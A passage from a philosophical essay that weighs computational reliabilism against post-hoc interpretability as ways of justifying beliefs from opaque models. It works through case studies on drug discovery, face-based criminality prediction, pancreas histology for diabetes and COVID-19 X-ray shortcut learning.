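No type of indicator is sufficient by itself, and Durán leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, add a problem they call "the tyranny of the few": researchers may have only a few indicators for a system, which then have too much influence on the verdict.

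### Baricitinib

Peter Richardson led the team that found baricitinib with BenevolentAI in 2020. An advocate of transparency would justify the proposal by citing the system's graph. According to the graph, baricitinib acts on AAK1 and GAK, two proteins associated with viral infection of cells, and on JAK1 and JAK2, which carry inflammatory signals. The graph also gave the team reasons to prefer baricitinib to other candidates, such as sunitinib and erlotinib.

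A reliabilist would cite the system's history and how other scientists received its result. Its search method had worked well on similar graphs, its data came from curated biomedical sources, and chemists and physicians had helped develop it. Favalli and colleagues then criticised the result, warning that blocking JAK1 and JAK2 would weaken the body's defences against viruses, which could expose some patients to infections such as shingles. Richardson's team largely agreed and accepted limits on which patients should get the drug.

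Randomised trials later supported the proposal. In RECOVERY, a British trial of about 8,000 hospital patients with COVID-19, 12% of those given baricitinib as well as usual care died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those given usual care alone. A trial like this justifies the belief that the drug helps such patients, regardless of how Richardson came up with the idea. It does not show how the drug helps. Baricitinib reduces inflammation, so patients could benefit from it even if it did nothing to keep the virus out of their cells.

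The BenevolentAI case supports computational reliabilism less than it seems to. Durán's definition requires knowing what share of the system's outputs are true, but he never gives that figure, and one success can't establish it. The share also depends on what an output means. Most drug candidates fail in trials, so a system is probably unreliable if its output means "this drug works", but may be quite reliable if it means "this drug is worth testing".

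The two kinds of justification are also hard to separate. Durán first presents the graph as evidence that a defender of transparency would cite, and later counts it as a reliability indicator because it builds known biology into the system. He imagines a variant, BenevolentAI*, that finds a drug through data analysis, with no graph or biological theory. He says researchers would be justified in believing its proposal only after they had connected it to what is known about COVID-19 and run some clinical trials. But the real system is better than the variant partly because scientists can see some of the reasons for its proposals and compare them with what they already know.

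### A network that sorted faces

Durán's example of an accurate but unreliable system is a network that classified men as criminals or non-criminals. For this network, Wu and Zhang (2016) used 1,856 photographs of Chinese men, of whom 730 were convicted criminals or wanted suspects. The 95% that Durán quotes is an AUC of 0.954, which measures how well the network ranked criminals above non-criminals. The network classified 89.5% of the photographs correctly.

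Durán still calls the network unreliable, for several reasons. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' movements well but was wrong about how they move, so accurate predictions don't prove that a model is right about the world. Developers can also raise a score through their choice of data and settings. Most importantly for Durán, the network did well only on technical performance. Wu and Zhang did not draw on criminology, psychology or law, although what counts as a crime depends on the law, and Durán dismisses such work as "just a bunch of data analysis".

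These reasons are hard to reconcile with Definition 2. If the network could identify criminals in all sorts of photographs nine times out of ten, most of its outputs would be true, with or without a theory. Durán has to say either that reliability requires more than true outputs or that the score was misleading. Durán and Pozzi instead write that the same network "can be deemed reliable" because of its accuracy, but that nobody should trust it. Durán's publications therefore apply the word "reliable" inconsistently to his main example.

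The score was probably misleading. The criminals' photographs came from police sources and the others from the internet, many of them from the websites of companies and law firms. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that any consistent difference between the two sources would let a network sort the photographs without learning anything about criminals. To demonstrate the problem, they trained a simple classifier to separate police mugshots from ordinary photographs in another collection. It classified 95.86% of the test images correctly. They then gave it 689 faces from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. Their classifier was highly accurate on its own data but could not identify criminals. Wu and Zhang's network may well have had the same fault.

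Wu and Zhang's check with random labels could not have revealed this, because it tested for overfitting, which means learning accidents of the sample. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the source of the photographs as thoroughly as their connection with crime, so the score would fall to chance whichever one the network had learned. Wu and Zhang also cropped the faces, removed the colour and added noise to hide differences between cameras, which reduced the network's accuracy to 77%. None of these steps would remove a difference in how the men posed. Critics thought the non-criminals were smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for obvious expressions and that their Chinese colleagues saw no smiles, only somewhat more relaxed faces. They conceded that they had not controlled for faint expressions or social class.

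Even if the scores were genuine, few of the men the network flagged would be criminals. Wu and Zhang did this calculation themselves, to calm fears about their work. They put the crime rate in China at 0.36%, and the network wrongly flagged 7% of non-criminals. At those rates, a man it labels a criminal has only a 4.39% chance of being one. Yet about 93% of all its outputs would be true, because the great majority of men are innocent and it would correctly clear most of them. Definition 2 doesn't specify whether to count all the outputs or only the accusations.

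Durán is right that the functions inside the network can't justify its outputs, but they might still expose a mistake, as he allows in a footnote on post-hoc explanations. In this case, Wu and Zhang searched the photographs for the features that best separated the two groups. In criminals, the upper lip was on average 23% more curved, and the angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 20% smaller. A smile stretches the mouth, which would widen that angle and flatten the lip, so one would expect these differences if the non-criminals were smiling. The measurements came from a separate analysis, but an explanation of the network that highlighted the mouth would have raised the same suspicion.

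It would not have done so for everyone. Bowyer and colleagues say that if one could question such an algorithm, its answers would be nonsensical, "ideally leading the creator to realize the flaw". But Wu and Zhang had the measurements and reported them as a discovery. Bowyer and colleagues exposed the fault in their own classifier without looking inside it, by trying it on faces from elsewhere. They also propose that journals reject any such study in which the faces for each label come from a different source, a rule they can apply without access to the model. A reliabilist can therefore explain what went wrong with the face network, though the explanation relies more on better tests than on Durán's complaint about missing theory.

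### Norman and Truetemp

Taken alone, the first sentence of Definition 2 is open to BonJour's objection about Norman, the reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his gift. It implies that a doctor who obeys a program of unknown origin is justified in believing its diagnoses as long as the program happens to be reliable. In 1990 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a case that is even closer to AI. A surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp that measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp has no idea why these thoughts occur to him and never checks them against a thermometer. One day he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer denies that he knows this.

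Some reliabilists accept that Truetemp is justified and say that he merely can't show it. Others add a condition that Goldman had already suggested, that a reliable process doesn't justify a belief if another reliable process available to the person would have led him to give it up. Truetemp could have reflected that people don't normally sense exact temperatures, and this might have made him doubt his thoughts. The condition supports the intuition that he isn't justified, but only because it takes into account what the believer has reason to think.

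Suppose the surgeon now tells Truetemp about the device and shows him a year of readings that agree with a good thermometer. Most people would say that he may believe his thoughts about the temperature from then on, even though he still doesn't know how the device works. He had lacked evidence that it was reliable, and a diagram of its circuits would not have replaced that evidence. This version of the case is the best support for Durán's claim that belief doesn't require an explanation. It also counts against the first sentence of Definition 2 on its own, since the device was equally reliable before Truetemp heard about it.

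### Which process has to be reliable

Reliabilists also face the *generality problem*, which the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in 1998. The process that produces a belief can be described more or less broadly, and it may be reliable under one description but not another. Imagine a program for reading chest X-rays that was right in 95% of 10,000 cases at the hospitals where its makers developed it. A new hospital with older scanners tries it on 40 patients whose diagnoses are known, and it is right about 32 of them, or 80%. A doctor there then uses it on an elderly woman. If the doctor's process is described simply as using the program, the estimate of its reliability is near 95%. If the description includes the old scanners, the estimate is 80%, and if it also includes the patient's age, there may be no estimate at all.

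The philosopher James Beebe replies, roughly, that one should keep narrowing the description until further narrowing no longer changes the success rate. If the scanners make a difference, the 95% is irrelevant to this doctor, and she can ignore age if it makes no further difference. The advice is sensible, but she may not have the data to follow it. With only 40 patients, the program's true success rate at her hospital could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%, and dividing the patients by age would leave even fewer in each group.

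Durán accepts that a system may be only "locally reliable". His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. Durán and Jongsma likewise say that its reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Agreement with local doctors is an imperfect measure, since doctors in different countries may reasonably prefer different treatments. Still, a hospital can't simply rely on another hospital's evidence. Durán's "appropriate range of cases" allows for such local differences, but he gives no rule for deciding the range.

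In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that the description must include the user. They discuss a rescue robot that labels what its camera sees, for example "door, 100%". A beginner may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The developer's way of forming beliefs from this output may be reliable even if the beginner's is not. At the new hospital, then, the program's success rate could stay the same while the doctors' beliefs became less reliable, because nobody had taught them when to doubt the program.

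Schmidt and Blatt also think that the required success rate depends on the stakes. The robot maps radiation for the police, and a mistake could endanger many people, so they would demand a much higher rate than for a harmless task. The kind of mistake matters too. Humphreys has objected that a few extreme errors can undermine a system that is nearly always right. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) tries to answer this objection.

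### Whether internalism comes back

All these replies require more of the believer, who has to know the indicators, judge whether they apply to her case, and decide how much reliability is enough. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism is a hybrid. An outside observer could say that a belief is justified simply because the process behind it is reliable, but a police officer using a robot can't take that outside view. To use the robot responsibly, she needs reasons she can access for thinking it is reliable. Durán and Formanek had in effect accepted this in 2018, when they required researchers to give reasons for trusting their checks.

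This brings back internalism about the believer, but not the demand to explain the algorithm, since the officer's reasons can be test results, training and a certificate. Durán can therefore give up the claim that reliability alone justifies belief and keep the claim that matters most for science, that evidence of reliability can justify believing a prediction nobody can explain. Definition 2 would become less simple, and he would still need to explain how to weigh the indicators. Without that explanation, two careful scientists could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a system is reliable.

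Most users can't weigh such evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt would leave much of the work to certifiers, institutions that test systems against public standards and whose word other people can reasonably take. They add that certifiers need a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems that the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Following the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, they argue that one needs some basic information about how a system works to know what errors to expect. For the X-ray program, a construction model might list the scanners that produced the training images, so that a certifier would know to test the program on older scanners. It would not explain why the program reached a particular diagnosis.

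## The case for tested insight drawn from opaque models

Evidence that a model is reliable can justify a prediction, but it does little to explain why the prediction is right. A network that accurately picks out compounds that kill a bacterium may have learned something about chemistry that nobody knows yet. To find out what that is, Oh would keep the network, use a post-hoc method to get a rough account of what it relies on, and test the claims about nature that the account suggests. The account will be partly wrong about the network, but on Oh's view a claim drawn from it can still be justified if the scientist states the account's limits and the claim survives a test.

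The first version of the paper, from December 2024, called the view *computational interpretabilism*. It has two principles, mediated understanding and bounded factivity.

### The two principles

*Mediated understanding* is the idea that scientists learn from a model through the interaction of its behaviour, the explanation method, what experts already know, and empirical tests. Suppose an explanation tool highlights a ring of atoms in most of the compounds that the chemist's network picks. She guesses that the ring does the killing, and tests this by making versions of one compound with and without it. She has used the model to form a hypothesis about the phenomenon, and her knowledge of chemistry also affects how she studies the model. She may set the tool to score groups of atoms, because single atoms mean little to a chemist. If the ring turns out not to matter, she has a reason to distrust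 the tool or to look for a fault in the records. Oh thinks this loop justifies the claims it produces, because it is the ordinary scientific cycle of guessing, testing and revising.

No step in the loop requires anyone to know how the network computes its answers. Oh agrees with Sullivan that the evidence connecting a model to the world matters more than this knowledge.

Factivity is the requirement that an explanation be true. Oh's *bounded factivity* relaxes this to "truth within explicitly acknowledged limits and simplifications". Oh models it on Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information sensibly settle for an option that is good enough. The chemist might say that, for compounds like those in the records, the network's predictions depend mostly on the ring, and accept that this claim fails for very different compounds.

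The first principle is the more important of the two. If only the version with the ring kills the bacterium, that result supports the claim about the ring even if the tool highlighted the ring by accident. Bounded factivity matters most for untested claims, because a scientist who believes one is relying on the explanation itself.

### Whether a partly false explanation can inform

Oh introduces bounded factivity to escape a dilemma taken from *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz's (2022) review of the philosophical literature on interpretability. People can follow an explanation of a large network only if it is simplified, which makes some of it false. An explanation with no falsehoods would be as hard to follow as the network. Rudin treats the same tension as a reason to avoid black boxes. Philosophers disagree about how much the tension matters. Some think only true explanations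 give understanding and simplifications are at best tools for reaching them. Others think a simplified account can itself give understanding. Oh agrees with the second group about understanding phenomena, but allows that an explanation of the model itself may have to meet a stricter standard.

Science offers plenty of precedents. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. It treats the molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. A student still learns something about real gases from it, for example that halving the volume at a constant temperature roughly doubles the pressure. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods *idealisations*.

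Some philosophers say the same about LIME's linear formulas. Critics call such a formula a rationalisation because it computes something quite different from the network and sometimes gives a different answer, but the gas law also misdescribes what molecules do and makes some wrong predictions. Like the gas law, LIME's formula is short enough for a person to follow. It gives some inputs a weight of exactly zero, which signals that they make little difference, just as the gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules. Because it covers only small changes to one case, it isolates the pattern that someone wants to know about, such as whether a slightly higher income would have got a person a loan. Biologists simplify far more drastically when they explain why vampire bats share food, using a model that assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

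This is a good answer to the claim that approximate explanations can never help, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation does. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, and they can calculate the error with a more accurate equation. A LIME user can check how often the formula agrees with the network on similar inputs, but the two may agree while relying on different features, as probably happened with ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. A weight of zero may mean that the network ignores an input, or only that the formula has given that input's weight to a correlated one.

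Oh also points out that a readable model is an approximation of nature, so people who accept readable models can't object to approximation as such. That is fair, but a post-hoc explanation adds a second approximation.

### Interpreting the whole model

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) provides the most exact part of the view. Each part of a traditional scientific model stands for something, a property the paper calls *elementwise representationality*. In Newton's equation for gravity, for example, one symbol stands for the mass of a planet and another for its distance from the sun. The paper illustrates the property with Laura, a fictional researcher who uses real data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. She first fits a straight line, which predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with the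 average grade in Portuguese, and 0.77 more for each extra point in Portuguese. She can read 0.77 as the strength of the association between the two grades.

Laura then trains a small neural network on all the data on each student, including age and parents' education. Her average squared error on new students falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of the network's weights stands for anything about students. Freiesleben and colleagues think it is hopeless to look for meaning in single parts of such a model, citing a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They propose treating only the whole model as representing the world, which they call *holistic representationality*, and calculating answers to scientific questions from its overall behaviour.

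This works only for certain questions. A network that learns by minimising squared error approximates a known target, the average outcome among cases with the same inputs. If Y is the mathematics grade and X is everything known about a student, the best possible model is m(X) = E[Y | X], where E means the average. Laura's question is simpler. She wants the average mathematics grade among students with a given Portuguese grade P, whatever else is true of them. She can get this from the best model by averaging again:

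E[Y | P] = E[m(X) | P]

She takes the students who got 14 in Portuguese, runs the network on each student's data, and averages its predictions. She does the same for every other grade and plots the averages. The result is a *conditional partial dependence plot*, one of several calculations that Freiesleben and colleagues call *property descriptors*. A property descriptor gives the right answer to a question about the world when applied to the best possible model, and nearly the right answer when applied to a model that is nearly as good.

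To draw an ordinary partial dependence plot, by contrast, Laura would set every student's Portuguese grade to 14 and leave everything else unchanged, which could create combinations that hardly ever occur in real students. An auditor may want to know how a model behaves on such cases, but a scientist who wants to learn about real students doesn't. Freiesleben and colleagues blame much of the controversy over post-hoc methods on a failure to distinguish these two purposes.

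Laura's answer can be wrong because her network is not the best possible model, or because she has too few students to average over. By retraining on resampled data, she can estimate both errors and draw a band around the curve that should contain the true average 95% of the time. The band is narrow for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17 and wide outside that range, mostly because of error in the network. The band depends on the untestable assumption that networks trained this way would be right on average.

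Laura can therefore say which question she has answered, for which students and with what likely error, which is a usable form of bounded factivity. But her answer is only an association between two grades, and it doesn't show that tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's mathematics. She could also have averaged the real mathematics grades without a network. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend their approach mainly where outcomes are hard to measure or lie in the future, so that the model can fill gaps in the data. They leave images as an open problem, because scientists ask about objects such as cells, and someone would first have to translate these into pixels.

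### Pancreas tissue and type 2 diabetes

Oh's one detailed example is an image study, discussed from its 2024 preprint. The final version is *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, in which Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026) looked for visible signs of type 2 diabetes in the pancreas. The disease involves the failure of β-cells, which make insulin and sit with other hormone-producing cells in small clusters called islets. Pathologists can't reliably tell from a slide whether a person had the disease.

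The team collected tissue from 100 living patients who were having pancreatic surgery at two German hospitals. Of these, 35 had type 2 diabetes. The researchers stained thin slices of the tissue for six markers:

- insulin, glucagon and somatostatin, which mark the β-, α- and δ-cells of the islets
- PECAM1, which marks blood vessels
- perilipin 1, which marks fat cells
- tubulin beta 3, which marks nerve fibres.

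Each patient had six single-stain slides and two fluorescent slides with three stains each. One fluorescent slide showed α-cells, δ-cells and nerves, and the other showed β-cells, blood vessels and fat.

The slides were too large for a network to process whole, so the team cut them into small squares. One network, already trained on ordinary photographs, turned each square into a list of numbers. A second network gave each square a weight, called attention, and combined the squares into a prediction. The team developed the models on 75 patients and tested them on the other 25, averaging 15 versions trained on different selections of patients. Models using the insulin, glucagon or somatostatin slides each had an AUC of 0.842. Models using the nerve stain had an AUC of 0.895, and those using the fluorescent slides with α-cells, δ-cells and nerves had the highest, 0.956.

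These scores are good, but they come from only 25 people. If six of them had diabetes, which would fit all three scores, there were 114 ways to pair a patient with diabetes and one without. The best model ranked 109 of those pairs correctly, and the nerve stain yielded six more correct pairs than the insulin stain. Klein and colleagues report that the nerve stain's lead is statistically significant, but they compared training runs tested on the same 25 people, so the result doesn't show that the lead would hold for other patients.

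To find out what the models relied on, the team mapped the attention weights onto the slides. They then applied several attribution methods to the squares that received the most attention weight. One was Integrated Gradients, which estimates each pixel's contribution by following the model's output as the image gradually changes from black to the real picture. The maps highlighted islets, fat cells, connective tissue and nerve structures.

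Klein and colleagues acknowledge that such maps show where a model's evidence lies but not why it matters. They therefore turned the highlighted regions into measurements, such as the area of connective tissue and the average distance from an islet to the nearest fat cell. They then used a regression model to see which were associated with diabetes, allowing for age, sex, body mass index, tumours, chronic pancreatitis and hospital. The table gives the results for the slides with one stain. The third column, calculated from the coefficients, is the change in the odds of diabetes when a measurement rises by one standard deviation.

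| Measurement | Coefficient | Change in odds | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of connective tissue | 0.524 | +69% | below 0.001 |
| Distance from islets to nearest fat cell | −0.633 | −47% | 0.007 |
| Number of fat-cell clusters | −0.401 | −33% | 0.011 |
| Area of fat-cell clusters | 0.266 | +30% | 0.035 |
| Area of islets | −0.237 | −21% | 0.216 |
| Number of islets | 0.088 | +9% | 0.404 |

Patients with diabetes tended to have more connective tissue, and their fat cells tended to be closer to their islets. Patients with more connective tissue also secreted less insulin.

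### How far the statistics confirm the explanations

The same 100 people supplied the images for the models, the maps and the statistical tests, so the regression did not use an independent sample. The team chose what to measure based on the regions the models had used to tell the two groups in this sample apart. A chance difference between those groups could therefore have produced both the highlighted region and the low p-value.

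The p-values are also too low for another reason. The regression treated 600 slides as separate observations, without adjusting for the fact that each of 100 people supplied six. Klein and colleagues explain that they couldn't make this adjustment because a person's diabetes status is the same on every slide. If each person's six slides were identical, the standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large, and none of the four associations would be significant at the usual 5% level. Real slides differ somewhat, so the correct standard errors are probably between the reported values and 2.4 times those values. For the distance to the nearest fat cell, the correct standard error may be close to the upper end, because the team measured that distance only on the insulin slides. A simpler test that counted each person once did find that islets were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes,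 but it didn't adjust for age or weight.

The fluorescent slides gave only one set of measurements per person, and none of these was significantly associated with having diabetes. The team attributes this partly to lower sensitivity, and they couldn't measure connective tissue on those slides. The number and size of the islets were still associated with how much insulin people secreted.

The most striking claims had the least testing. Oh writes that markers for α-cells, δ-cells and nerves outperformed those for β-cells, which challenges the usual focus on β-cells. But when the team used one stain at a time, the α-, δ- and β-cell markers did equally well. The best fluorescent slides had two islet stains rather than one, and the team thinks the second stain probably gave the model more robust information about the islets. The regression in the table includes no measurement of nerves. Tubulin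 beta 3, the nerve marker, also occurs at low levels in islet cells, including β-cells, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the model detected nerve fibres, islet cells or both.

Oh also credits the explanations with the hypothesis that nearby fat cells harm the islets by releasing chemical signals. Klein and colleagues, however, say their results support that hypothesis, and they cite a 2019 paper for it whose first author is on their team. They had decided to stain for fat cells before they trained any model. The explanations may have drawn attention to the distance between fat cells and islets, but people already thought that fat might matter. Researchers with tissue from new patients could now measure that distance without a network. If they found the same difference, the claim would be well supported as an association, though they would need other experiments to show that the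 fat cells do harm.

### Seeing what one expects

Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors warned in 2021 that people draw overconfident conclusions from post-hoc explanations in health care because they read their own expectations into the explanations. Oh replies that human experts have the same bias, yet nobody concludes that medicine should replace their judgement with fixed if-then rules. Scientists manage the bias by testing their interpretations. Oh responds similarly to Rudin's complaint that some explanations are incomplete or reveal bad reasoning. An explanation of a single case can still suggest a hypothesis or expose an exception, and scientists learn something when they discover that a model relies on the wrong feature.

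These replies are reasonable as long as the tests could prove an interpretation wrong. The pancreas study shows how easily a heat map can fit more than one interpretation. On the slides with one stain, the model for fat cells assigned more attention to them in people without diabetes. On the fluorescent slides, the fat stain got more attention in people with diabetes, and Klein and colleagues took this to suggest that fat cells may play a critical role in the disease. They warn against comparing the two kinds of slide directly, so the results need not conflict. But it is hard to say what pattern of attention would have counted against a role for fat. The regression was a better test because it could have found no association.

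### Reasons that could justify an output and reasons that produced it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, object that post-hoc methods promise one kind of reason and at most deliver another. A *motivating* reason is what leads someone to act, and a *normative* reason counts in favour of the action. They imagine a man who suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood to get it tested. His wish for a test explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

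When a bank's model refuses someone a loan, LIME may give low income as the reason. LIME gets this reason by fitting a straight line to a small part of a complicated curve, and it would fit a different line for another applicant. Low income might be a good reason to refuse the loan without being why the model refused it, though the applicant will assume it was. Babic and colleagues conclude that institutions should stop promising to reveal the model's internal reasons and openly defend the decisions themselves. They compare a reliable and justifiable model to paracetamol, which people trust although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

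Their examples are decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a kidney, and the person affected may well want the real reason. But if the chemist shows that compounds kill the bacterium only when they have the ring, her claim about nature holds whether or not the network relied on the ring. The objection therefore does little to weaken claims that scientists have tested independently.

Unfaithful explanations do more damage to claims that researchers haven't tested. A network's accuracy supports an idea about nerves only if the network used the nerves. If the heat map is plausible but doesn't show what the network used, the score of 0.956 doesn't support the idea, and the researchers have only a guess. Oh's argument therefore needs explanations that are reasonably faithful to the model, but Oh mostly assumes that they are. The first version of the paper sets aside methods that do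 no better than assigning importance at random. The revised version assumes methods that are "task-specific and properly validated". It also notes that general-purpose methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be less reliable than methods designed for a particular task, yet Integrated Gradients is one of the methods Klein's team used.

### What counts as a bound

Oh admits that bounded factivity has no measurable criterion yet, and asks what would count as sufficient bounds and how to measure faithfulness when the goal is to understand a phenomenon. Oh also concedes that the argument relies mainly on one case study and leaves out generative models, which produce text or images. The missing criterion is the more serious problem, because without one a defender can always call a bad explanation an approximation whose limits nobody had noticed.

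Laura's plot suggests that a criterion might include a precise question, a range of cases and an estimate of the error. The pancreas study has looser bounds. Its patients were all of European ethnicity and all needed surgery, and the tissue came from limited parts of the organ. These facts help a reader judge whom the findings apply to, but not how far the heat maps departed from what the networks computed. Oh's defence of approximate explanations depends on scientists being aware of that departure.

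## Whether reliability can be shown without looking inside

Durán and Rudin both want reliable models, but they disagree about how to show that a model is reliable. Durán thinks tests and good scientific practice are enough, while Rudin thinks people should also be able to read the model. A hard case for Durán comes from 2020, when several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way and found that they relied heavily on image features unrelated to the disease.

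### X-rays from different places

The earlier teams had mostly taken their images of sick and healthy patients from different places. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a collection of this kind. Its 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and its 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the images, would therefore separate the sick from the healthy. The team also assembled a second collection from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from one. They trained networks on each collection and tested them on both. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives the scores as AUCs:

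| Training images | New images from the same collection | Images from the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, websites and the American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing when it was tested on images from elsewhere, and the second lost about 60%. Nine other network designs had similar drops, including three that other researchers had built specifically to detect COVID-19. The team also tested whether the gap arose because images chosen for publication show more obvious disease than ordinary hospital images do. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* likewise concludes that such networks probably learned irrelevant features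 and would do badly on images from new sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for those features using Expected Gradients, an extension of the Integrated Gradients method from the pancreas study, to map which pixels affected the output most. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the *laterality markers*, letters on an X-ray that show which side is left or right.

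To test how the markers affected the network's output, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. In the positive image, the odds fell from about 22,000:1 to about 79:1, so the network still classified it as COVID-19 with high confidence. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had so large an effect. The team later repeated the experiment on a random sample of images and confirmed that the markers mattered throughout the collection.

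### What exposed the shortcut

The test on images from elsewhere showed that something was wrong, but not what. The maps suggested that the network used the markers, and the swap confirmed it. But anyone who can submit an edited image and read the output can do the swap without seeing the network's weights.

Researchers could also have reached the idea without the maps. When DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the images from each source, they could see the differences in the markers and along the borders. Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni had already shown that networks could score well on such data when given only the borders of the X-rays, with the lungs removed. A reader who knew where the images came from could have suspected a shortcut before anyone trained a network, as Bowyer and colleagues did with the photographs of criminals.

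Other teams had looked inside their networks without noticing a problem. The developers of COVID-Net, one of the best-known of these systems, published maps for three images and reported no sign of a shortcut. DeGrave found a large drop in performance with the same design and suspects that it had learned one anyway. Several other teams had examined only one to three images each. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux describe a network whose heat maps matched the areas that radiologists consider important, but their experiments also showed that the database was biased. A reassuring map is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound, especially if its developers chose which maps to publish.

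Finding the markers didn't repair the network either. When DeGrave and colleagues cropped them out of the images and retrained it, its performance on images from elsewhere did not improve. They think it probably switched to other shortcuts, of which there were many. Better data helped more, with positive and negative images taken from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. The network's AUC on the American and published images rose from 0.70 to 0.80, although it had only about a twentieth as many training images.

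So far, this favours testing over looking inside, but an external test can miss a shortcut that works in both collections. In both, a larger share of men than of women had COVID-19, and networks of the same design could easily learn to tell men from women in an X-ray. Part of the score of 0.76 might therefore come from recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from detecting the disease, and that hospitals should not use such models until someone has examined them with explanation methods.

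That recommendation goes further than their evidence. They didn't measure how much of the external score depended on the patient's sex, and a researcher could do so without looking inside the model by scoring it on men and women separately. The explanation methods are most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for, if the maps show them. Sex affects the whole X-ray, and DeGrave acknowledges that the maps did not clearly point to it.

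### Errors that are rare but serious

Even a well-designed test can miss an error that happens once in 100,000 cases. In a 2020 talk, Humphreys argued that such "statistically insignificant but serious errors" can end trust in an algorithm, however high its success rate. Durán illustrates the problem with a face recognition program that helps the police identify suspects. If the program identifies the wrong person once, its success rate hardly changes, but Humphreys would say that it no longer provides a basis for knowledge. Forensic experts may tolerate a rare mistake if they also have DNA evidence, but they have more reason to worry when the program's match is their only evidence.

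Humphreys's objection combines two concerns. The first is the harm an error does. That harm may raise the success rate people should demand, but it doesn't make the next match less likely to be correct. The second is what an error reveals about the algorithm. Durán cites a well-known image classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. If it labels a husky a wolf because the dog is standing in snow, that mistake casts doubt on its labels for every other animal in snow, including the correct ones.

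The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, another of Durán's examples, shows how much a single error can reveal. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software tried to store a number that was too large for the space provided. The engineers had reused the software from the Ariane 4, on which it had always worked, but the Ariane 5 flew differently and reached higher horizontal speeds. The software's good record came from a different range of cases, so nobody could reasonably treat the failure as one bad result among many good ones.

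Durán agrees that Humphreys has found a serious problem, though he thinks it affects every theory of how to justify an algorithm's output. That seems right, since a readable model can also make rare and terrible mistakes. He replies that users should diagnose a serious error before they give up on the algorithm. They first need to find out whether the error was random, caused for example by a passing hardware fault. If it was, they had bad luck and can go on trusting the algorithm. They can check by running it again under similar conditions. If the same error comes back, it is almost certainly systematic.

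This test is useful for faulty hardware but does little for most neural networks. A trained classifier normally gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so nearly all its errors will come back. Durán then has to rely on his advice about systematic errors, which he traces to a fault in the reliability indicators, the evidence that people had for trusting the algorithm:

- An indicator may be *inadequate* in new circumstances. A face recognition program that works on bare faces may fail when people wear masks. Durán says its users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or the developers adapt the program. People treat their eyesight the same way in fog.
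- An indicator may be *incorrect*. Durán thinks this happened with Wu and Zhang's network for recognising criminals, whose users had only its accuracy to go on. They may keep using an indicator until a better one becomes available that would make them give up their belief in the output. Then they have to revise their judgement.
- An indicator may be *missing*. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. Nobody had considered that possibility. Durán's remedy is to give more weight to scientific debate and human checks in critical cases, such as a doctor looking at the patient's history.

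Each piece of advice is sensible, but most of it applies only after someone has noticed the error. The users of the COVID-19 networks had an incorrect indicator, the score of 0.992, and by Durán's rule they could keep relying on it until a better one was available. The rule doesn't require them to look for one. The NarxCare case also partly supports the other side, because a doctor who can see that a few prescriptions for a dog raised the score can correct it in a minute instead of having to search the whole record. Durán admits that his conditions probably won't cover every case. He also suspects that Humphreys is asking for more certainty than any theory could provide.

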